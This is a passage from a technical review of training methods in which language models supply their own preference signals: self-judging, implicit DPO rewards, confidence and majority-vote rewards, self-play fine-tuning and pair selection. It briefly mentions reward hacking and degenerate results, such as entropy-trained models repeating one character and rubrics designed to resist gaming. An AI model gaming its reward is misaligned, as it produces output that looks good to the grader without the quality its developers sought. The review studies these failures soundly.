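|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat pairs | 58.9% | 84.2% |
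| RewardBench, safety | 69.2% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| HelpSteer2, human ratings | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 77.8% | 78.9% |

The overall RewardBench score was higher than the 87.0% that the same model reached after repeated training on human-labelled pairs. But the gains were very uneven. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench fluctuated between rounds and barely changed overall. One possible reason is that the training pairs mostly teach the judge to detect answers to the wrong question. It could still miss a plausible error in an answer to the right question.

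These results are all about judging. Wang and colleagues suggested using the judge to choose pairs for DPO or a self-rewarding loop, but did not use it to train a model to write answers.

### Agreement with earlier verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) needs no answer pairs with a known winner, because the judge produces its own labels. The judge compares the two answers in a pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer or +1 if it favours the second. The average shows which answer the judge currently favours. The method adds this average to the average of the labels that the same pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

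For example, suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer and three favour the second. The current average is −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second answer wins despite the current majority. If the sum is zero, the pair has no label and gives no reward.

Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises those that don't. A judgment with the right verdict also earns a small bonus if its written reasoning is close in meaning to that of the other judgments. Liang and colleagues tested the resulting judges on five benchmarks, with the following averages.

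| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Labels from the current majority only | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The earlier labels seem to matter most. Without them, the 8B judge's average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's. Half of the 4B judge's improvement came from the JudgeBench benchmark, where its score rose from 50.0 to 56.1. A verdict counts as correct there only if the judge gives it with the answers in either order, so the training reduced position bias as well as errors about quality.

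Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to select the training data, removing every pair on which all eight verdicts already matched the human label. A more fundamental problem is that a judge can be consistently wrong. If it has always preferred the wrong answer to some prompt, its past and present verdicts will agree, and the method will reinforce the mistake. The benchmark gains suggest that this happened less often than useful corrections did, at least over four passes through the data. The evidence for ConsistRM, like that for the Self-Taught Evaluator, covers only judging.

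### Learning to judge from problems with checkable solutions

By 2025, developers were using self-judgment in much larger models. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters. Where possible, the model trained on verifiable rewards, such as whether code passed its tests. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, it compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them.

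Kimi Team first used public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as a critic and compared them against written criteria, or rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general values the company wants in an assistant, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking. Human annotators wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria could be mandatory, but the critic could weigh the others against its own judgment of what makes a good answer.

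The critic also kept learning during this stage from the current policy's answers to problems with verifiable rewards, though Kimi Team describes the update only in general terms. If the policy writes two solutions to a maths problem, only one of which reaches the correct result, and the critic ranks the wrong one higher, a program can detect the mistake and training can correct it. Some of what the critic learns this way, such as how to follow a long argument or notice an unsupported step, may also help it judge essays or advice.

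This gives the critic a source of correction that the meta-judge lacked. The critic also trains on answers from the current policy, so its training data changes along with the text it has to grade. For subjective tasks, the method relies on skills carrying over from tasks with verifiable answers, because learning to recognize a correct proof doesn't directly teach a critic to recognize the better of two poems.

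Kimi Team says they do carry over, but doesn't compare its critic with one that stayed fixed. In July 2025, Kimi K2 was the highest-ranked open model on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. That result reflects all of the model's training, including a squared loss that a later section explains, so it can't show how much the critic contributed to the judging or the answers.

### The practice in 2026

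Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extended rubric-based judging from conversations to coding, search and other tasks in which the model uses tools. It uses generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate an answer in text. These supplement the verifiable rewards by judging finer qualities, such as whether an answer has the right amount of detail or a generated document looks good. Kimi Team used several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. The paper does not specify whether the policy still judged itself, though the older Kimi K2 checked the answers for one set of visual puzzles.

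DeepSeek-AI, another Chinese developer, states more explicitly in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the policy is its own judge: "the actor network natively functions as the GRM" (generative reward model). For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-AI stopped using separate reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answers together.

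DeepSeek-AI says that this makes the scores highly robust, because the model can reason when it judges, and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It gives no figures for the judge and doesn't compare it with a separate judge. The report is good evidence that a leading developer of open models found the practice workable at a very large scale, but it is weak evidence of how much the practice helps.

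The self-judging also took place one step before the final model. DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. In this last stage, the training signal came from comparing the single model's word probabilities with the specialists' on answers the single model had written.

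Researchers have also begun to train the rubrics. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a generator writes a rubric for each prompt as a weighted list of criteria, and a judge scores the policy's answers against it. Reinforcement learning trains both the generator and the policy.

### Whether a better judge leads to better answers

Wu and colleagues' results in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggest that judging and answering can improve separately. Over the last two rounds of training, the win rate rose by 6.8 points while the judge's agreement with people fell by 3.7 points.

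The most direct test is to train several policies in the same way, each with a different judge. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with the help of human critiques, compares four fixed judges this way, using the same prompts, starting model and settings for each policy. But this requires a full training run for every judge.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) has the judge pick the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament, which takes less compute than training a policy against it. This tests whether the judge can select good answers, but not what happens once a policy starts adapting to its choices.

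In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that more accurate judges of creative writing often produced worse policies. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, which it did correctly 79% of the time. They then used this model's preferences as the standard for the rest of the study and trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict them. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than those that gave only the verdict.

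Each judge then chose between pairs of new stories from a policy, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on those choices. The large model compared stories from the trained policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. The table shows the ratings when the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters.

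| Judge | Policy's peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, trained | 961 | not given |
| Verdict only, untrained | 476 | not given |
| Reasoning, trained | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning, untrained | not given | 542 |

Training the judge clearly helped the verdict-only version. It also raised the reasoning version's peak performance, but that policy later fell below the one with an untrained judge. Stopping the reasoning judge's training early sometimes produced a better policy, even though the judge was less accurate.

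The written reasoning may not explain this result, because the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with ordinary fine-tuning. The large model that rated the stories was also a verdict-only judge, so it might share some preferences with the smaller ones. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The judges stayed fixed while the policies changed, so the experiment doesn't test the continual updates that Kimi K2 used.

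Raychev and colleagues found that larger verdict-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy even when the judges were bigger than the policy. A model that grades its own answers can't have a judge larger than itself, so it may miss some of the improvement a larger, separate judge could provide.

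## Taking a score from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its answers

A judge has to write out a grade, which depends on the wording of its instructions. Researchers have also produced preference signals without asking for a judgment, using either the probability a language model assigns to an answer or the agreement among its answers to the same question. These scores measure probability or agreement rather than quality, so their usefulness depends on how closely they correlate with quality.

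### Reusing the implicit reward

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO, β log(π_θ/π_ref), can score any answer, including answers that were not in the training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward to label new preference pairs, a method called DICE.

In each round the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair for DPO. The model from the start of the round becomes the reference model, so the implicit reward in the next round reflects only what the latest round of training changed.

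Left alone, these scores favoured long answers. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

score = implicit reward − α · |y|,

where |y| is the number of characters. They searched for the α that brought the average difference in length closest to zero. In one experiment this was 0.023, which cut the difference to −21 characters. To take invented rewards, suppose answer A has an implicit reward of 40 and runs to 2,000 characters, while answer B has a reward of 30 and runs to 1,400. The penalties are 46 and 32.2, so B wins by −2.2 to −6.

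Half of the pairs in each round came from the original preference data. Chen and colleagues added them because the implicit reward is imperfect, and a model trained only on its own labels may reinforce its mistakes or forget what it learned earlier. The table shows length-controlled win rates after two rounds.

| | Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3 8B, Arena-Hard |
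|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 10.17% | 18.20% | 22.32% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 4.96% | 1.89% | 21.04% | 24.04% |
| The model's own written grades | 14.14% | 13.47% | 21.80% | 27.99% |
| DICE | 20.71% | 18.45% | 27.55% | 39.13% |

The comparison with written grades is somewhat unfair because these models were not trained on examples of grading, which made a large difference in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose β for each method, so Arena-Hard is the cleaner test, and DICE leads there too.

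Most of the improvement depended on the length penalty. After one round, Zephyr reached 13.32% without the penalty or the original data, 15.92% with the original data mixed in, 18.88% with the penalty alone and 19.03% with both. Doubling the penalty lowered the result with both to 14.91%. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

DICE still needs preference pairs, both for the initial DPO training and for the mixture. These pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, so the preferences come more from a stronger model than from people. The score measures how much earlier training raised an answer's probability. It is useful if that training taught the model something general about good answers, and less useful if it mostly taught the model to favour particular words.

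### Why the implicit reward can misjudge a paraphrase

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that wording matters a lot. They compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which uses one extra layer to convert the language model's internal representation of an answer into a number. They trained both from the same six language models, with the same pairs and loss, then measured how often each gave the better answer the higher score.

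| Training data | Test answers | Implicit reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| | Maths and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| | Maths from another dataset | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The problem is clearer in a smaller experiment, in which Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of the same answers, the reward models were right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

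The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the reward of "Yes, I agree" means raising the probability of those words, which takes probability from other words that could have appeared in the same places. "Absolutely, that's my view" can therefore lose reward even though it means the same thing. An ordinary reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

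Other researchers had suggested a different reason: the model that provides an implicit reward also has to produce the answers, which is often harder than checking them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and found that a model could learn to check routes without learning to produce them. Its implicit reward ranked a valid route above an invalid one in 99.3% of test cases, yet the model could not write a single valid route.

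These results seem to conflict with a test of DICE. Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same preferences. The results may differ because DICE scores a model's own answers, which use wording the model already favours. The implicit reward also had an advantage in this test. The 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, where each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers by length-corrected implicit reward. The implicit reward is probably more reliable on such wide gaps than on ordinary pairs.

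### Rewarding confidence

The implicit reward depends on earlier preference training, but a model's confidence is available without it. If a model tends to be surer of its correct answers, training it towards confident answers should also make it more accurate. One measure of confidence is the average log probability of the T tokens in an answer:

(1/T) · Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. Another measure is low entropy, which takes in the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens:

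reward = −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and a second token a 10% chance. The entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. If the model writes the second token, that token's log probability is −2.3, but the entropy is still 0.33.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that neither the model's own probabilities nor the agreement among its answers gives the probability that an answer is right. Drawing on earlier work, they say low entropy is a useful reward only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the task.

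Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. They trained mostly on the benchmark questions themselves, without the correct answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
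|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Matching the majority answer | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

A reward for formatting the answer correctly, or a random reward, produced about a third of the average gain. The rest seems to come from rewarding confidence. The confidence reward's lead over majority voting comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods average 65.4% and 65.6%.

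Text can also be predictable without being right. Multiplying the token probabilities together favours short answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while fifty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.08. Averaging removes this bias but favours repeated text, which is very easy to predict. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimise entropy, and the model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. The paper reports better results with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform.

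He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on one small model in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and saw both problems. The product of probabilities led to very short answers, and the two averaged measures led to repetition. They also trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct.

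Confidence rewards need only questions, apart from the data used to train the starting model. They measure the model's certainty, so they can bring out correct answers that it already favors, but they reward confident mistakes in the same way.

### Using a second model's probabilities

A model can raise its own confidence without learning anything. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, therefore take the probabilities from a second model, which stays fixed. The reward for each token is

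log π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_φ is the second model. An answer scores well if the second model finds it unsurprising. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so the method matches them up by character position.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The model in training gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3, while the second model gives Sydney 0.1 and Canberra 0.85.

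| Answer | Log probability, model in training | Log probability, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.36 | −2.30 |
| Canberra | −1.20 | −0.16 |

Rewarding the model's own confidence would strengthen the wrong answer. The second model corrects it, but would not if it shared the mistake.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models from four families using rewards from a larger Google model, gemma-3n-E4B-it. They used prompts from UltraFeedback but none of its ratings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts with those of its starting version, counting a tie as half a win. Every trained model beat its starting version, with win rates ranging from 52.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to 71.4% for the base Qwen2.5-0.5B.

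Part of the gain did not depend on the second model's knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B still beat its starting version 55.8% of the time when the second model's weights were random. With trained second models, the win rate was between about 59% and 70%, and larger second models generally produced higher rates.

The evidence is mixed for Gorbett and Shirazi's claim that their method matches DPO. Their version of OLMo-1B won 44.0% of comparisons with a DPO-trained version, so DPO was ahead. Against a third model, the two did about equally well, with win rates of 36.2% and 37.6%. Gorbett and Shirazi also report results that favour cross-model entropy over a model's own entropy, but they list the lack of a direct comparison among the paper's limitations.

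This training uses no preference labels, though it depends indirectly on whatever data the second model's developers used to teach it to follow instructions. The score measures how familiar an answer is to that model, so it may be high for a conventional mistake and low for an original but correct answer. The trained model might also drift towards the second model's style. Gorbett and Shirazi did not observe this, but they did not test long training runs.

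### Preferring the answer that most samples reach

Repeated attempts at a problem give another kind of evidence. There are many ways to get a sum wrong and usually only one correct result, so an answer that keeps coming up is more likely to be right. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned this into preference training. The model writes k solutions to a problem, and each solution receives as many votes as there are solutions with the same final answer:

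V(y) = number of the k solutions whose final answer matches that of y.

A solution with the most votes becomes the chosen answer, and one with the fewest becomes the rejected answer. For school and competition maths, Prasad and colleagues initially kept a pair only if at least half of the solutions agreed.

Suppose the question is how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. Out of eight solutions, five give the answer 95, two give 105 and one gives 135. The method ranks a solution that gives 95 above the one that gives 135. If the votes had been split three, three and two, it would have dropped the problem.

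The number of votes also enters the loss. Each pair has a weight w, which is the difference in votes divided by k, here (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The loss is

−w · log σ(βΔ_θ),

plus a term, also weighted by w, that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. A unanimous answer therefore counts for more than a narrow majority, provided the model can find a different answer to reject. On GSM8K, the weighting raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.0% after one round and from 62.6% to 63.9% after two.

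Prasad and colleagues compared this with pairs picked by an outside reward model and with pairs labelled using the correct answers. The maths results are for the base Llama-3 8B model after two rounds. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they used the instruction-tuned version.

| Source of the preference | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
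| Outside reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% | 11.3% (one round) |
| Agreement | 63.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% | not tested |

Training on votes came within a point of training on the correct answers. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to a correlation of about 0.8 between an answer's share of the votes and its accuracy. The trained model also scored higher on GSM8K with a single attempt than the original model did by voting over eight attempts (51.8%).

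The method needed training problems written by people, but not the answers to them. The model generated more problems from these examples. For each of the two maths benchmarks, Prasad and colleagues also used about 800 problems with known answers to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep.

Voting works for maths because a program can extract the final answer, such as "95", from two very different solutions and check whether they match. Two essays almost never match word for word, and grouping them by meaning would solve only part of the problem. Agreement is evidence of correctness when right answers are the same and wrong answers vary. Good essays vary too, so the most common kind may just be the most conventional.

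Even in maths, consensus can be wrong. He et al. analyse a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer, under the same KL-penalised objective that DPO starts from. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer's probability rises from 60% to 80%, whether it is right or wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) identifies a further danger when a model trains on many problems at once. Training on all of the problems reinforces anything that affects every answer, such as a bias towards a particular number, while knowledge specific to one problem is reinforced only by training on that problem.

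### Playing the model against its training data

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), labels each answer by its source, so it needs neither votes nor scores. For every prompt in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, it treats the dataset's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. The loss is −log σ(λΔ_θ), which is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and with π_t, the model at the start of the round, as the reference model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the dataset's answers and less likely to produce its own earlier ones.

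The signal disappears once the model writes exactly like the dataset. Take any two answers, a and b. If both sources produce them equally often, then a wins against b as often as b wins against a. With Δ_θ for the log-ratio gap between a and b, the average loss for the two cases is

½[−log σ(λΔ_θ) − log σ(−λΔ_θ)].

This has its minimum at Δ_θ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, because every push in one direction is balanced by an equal push in the other.

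The signal also weakens as the model approaches that point. If each round reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and the model is flexible enough to represent it, Chen and colleagues prove that the new policy is proportional to

π_t · (π_data / π_t)^(1/λ),

where π_data is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Suppose the dataset gives answer a 80% of the time and b 20%, while the model starts at 50% for each. With λ = 2, the model's probability of a rises to 66.7% after one round, 73.9% after two and 77.1% after three. The gains shrink from 16.7 points to 7.2 and then 3.2. All of this assumes unlimited data. With one dataset answer per prompt, a model could keep learning to tell apart the particular answers it has seen.

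Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a version of Mistral-7B that had already been fine-tuned on the dataset SPIN used. Over four rounds, its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point combined. More ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset added less than a point. After the second round, SPIN also did better than a version trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had rated, even though SPIN used no preference labels.

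SPIN measures resemblance to the dataset, which limits how much the model can improve. If the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN still treats the model's answer as the worse one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the target answers as human-generated. But the prompts and answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so the 7-billion-parameter model was learning to imitate those models.

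## Choosing which scored answers to train on

After scoring the sampled answers, developers have to choose which ones to train on. Most methods need pairs, and eight answers to a prompt can form 28 pairs, while 200 can form 19,900. Yuan and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, which is one of many ways to choose.

### Eight answers and the pairs they can form

Suppose a judge grades eight answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 5. Answer A averages 4.67, B and C 4.33, D and E 4.00, F 3.67, G 3.00 and H 0.67. H scored low because it stopped after one sentence.

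| Rule | Training examples | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over H | Everything about B to G |
| Best of eight against the worst of five drawn at random | A over H five times in eight, otherwise usually A over G | Everything about the other six |
| Best against all others | A over each of the other seven | The order among B to H |
| Minimum gap of one point | 13 pairs, seven of which reject H | All close comparisons, such as A over B |
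| All pairs | 26 pairs | The two ties, B with C and D with E |
| All answers with their scores | Eight scored answers | Nothing |

Ordinary DPO also ignores the size of the score gaps. Only the losses in later sections can keep that information, because they use the scores themselves.

A over H is the pair most likely to be ranked correctly, but training on it may only teach the model to finish its answers, which it nearly always does already. Training on A over B could teach it something subtler, but the two would have tied if a single grade had differed by one point.

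In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) pair the best answer with each of the others. They prompt a model to solve each maths problem in eight different ways, score the solutions and form seven pairs. They argue that using the other 21 possible pairs would devote training to ranking inferior approaches. The second-best solution, for example, would be rejected when paired with the best but chosen when paired with a worse one. Those two labels are consistent, but they push the solution's probability in opposite directions.

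### Ties on a five-point scale

A judge that scores in whole points from 0 to 5 has only six possible scores, and if it gives most answers a 4, few usable pairs remain. Averaging repeated gradings makes the scale finer. Three gradings allow 16 possible averages, and the 11 gradings in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* allow 56.

Another remedy is to read the judge's token probabilities. Just before the judge writes its grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade s, and these give an expected grade:

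expected grade = Σ s · p(s).

Take two answers, P and Q, with these invented probabilities.

| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Q | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.8 |

The most likely grade is 4 for both answers, so a judge that always gives its most likely grade would tie them. If the judge samples one grade for each answer, the answers tie 42% of the time, P wins 45% of the time and Q wins 13%. Averaging three sampled grades reduces ties to 19% and raises P's share to 69%, but Q still wins 12% of the time. Using the expected grade puts P first every time and requires grading each answer only once.

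Calculating an expected grade requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. It also works less well if the judge writes an explanation before grading, as Yuan and colleagues' judge did, because the probabilities then depend on that particular explanation. For example, a judge that has just written "this fully answers the question" may put nearly all its probability on one grade. Developers can sample several explanations and average the expected grades, but this brings back much of the computation that the method avoids.

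A finer scale isn't necessarily more accurate. Two answers with expected grades of 4.02 and 4.01 are no longer tied, but the difference is very weak evidence that one is better.

### Wide gaps and extreme answers

Since small score gaps may be noise, many developers set a minimum gap and drop every pair below it. *Ada-RS* (2026) describes a filter that instead accepts each pair with a probability that depends on its gap. Mohsin and colleagues keep some close pairs when they train the model to carry out a chosen approach well. On their scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of these pairs have gaps below 0.15. The model has revised its weaker solutions by then, so most of the differences left to learn are small.

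A wide score gap between two answers does not guarantee that the preference label is correct. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the pairs with the widest gaps under one reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about as well on a standard benchmark.

Pairs with a wide score gap can also make poor training data even when the labels are right. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled between 5 and 400 answers per prompt, scored them with a separate reward model and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with five samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the best of 400 answers is usually better than the best of five.

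To find out why, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs and trained four models on each dataset, using 200 samples per prompt. They then repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates from the 400-sample run. The model's win rate before training was 23.75%.

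| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: nearest μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Nearest μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Nearest μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Nearest μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Nearest μ + 2σ | 28.42% | not applicable |

Pairs with the smallest score gaps gave the worst results, but rejecting the lowest-scoring answer was also clearly worse than rejecting one near μ − 2σ. Results varied little when the rejected answer scored between μ − 2σ and μ.

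Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. In their theoretical argument, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n) for n samples, so the DPO loss soon becomes too small for the model to learn much from it. But this argument uses the reward model's scores in the loss, which ordinary DPO does not do. A simpler explanation is that extreme answers are easy to tell apart, so the model quickly learns to separate them by some obvious flaw.

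The μ − 2σ rule would not have helped with only eight answers, because μ − 2σ is about 1.2 for A to H and the nearest answer is still H. In practice, Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler rule, pairing the best of all n answers with the worst of five drawn at random. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, well inside the range that worked. All four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

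### Gaps the model has not yet learned

The most useful pair may be one with a clear difference that the model does not yet recognise. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, measure this by subtracting the model's implicit reward gap from the score gap:

|Δ_r| − |βΔ_θ|.

Suppose the model's implicit reward gap is already 4 between A and H, but only 0.5 between A and G. The pair A over H then gets 4 − 4 = 0, while the pair A over G gets 1.67 − 0.5 = 1.17, so the rule selects the second pair. Before training, the implicit reward gap is zero for every pair, so Huang and colleagues use β times the average log probability per token instead.

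The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one example, a reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. With the absolute values, the measure is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, but without them it would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, making the pair look extremely valuable. But the rule also gives a low value to pairs where the language model is confidently wrong and has the most to learn.

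Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs, ranked by their rule. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. The rule also did better than choosing pairs by the largest score gap alone or the smallest implicit reward gap alone. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which multiplies the score gap by an estimate of DPO's gradient weight, σ(−βΔ_θ), and picks the pair with the largest product.

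Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that one rule for selecting training pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rates over choosing pairs at random. The rule selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on pairs of the models' own fresh answers. The rule did sometimes prevent a small model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability during training. These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, whose rule favours small implicit gaps.

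### The delta learning hypothesis

A model that trains on its own answers rarely gets examples much better than what it can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it can still improve. They hypothesize that preference training on some pairs can teach a model to write better answers than the chosen ones, even if imitating the chosen answers would make it worse or leave it unchanged. The difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, or delta, gives the model a direction in which to improve.

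The first experiment used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when DPO trained the model to prefer three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the model can extend the difference between paired answers far past any sensible point.

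Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that already followed instructions, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge, and this matched GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time. Training raised the 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averaged only 57.5. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

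To see how much the size of the delta mattered, they repeated the training with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the two models' scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. This figure is an average over a whole dataset, in which some pairs have large gaps and in others the worse answer is marked as preferred, so it is not a suitable minimum for individual pairs.

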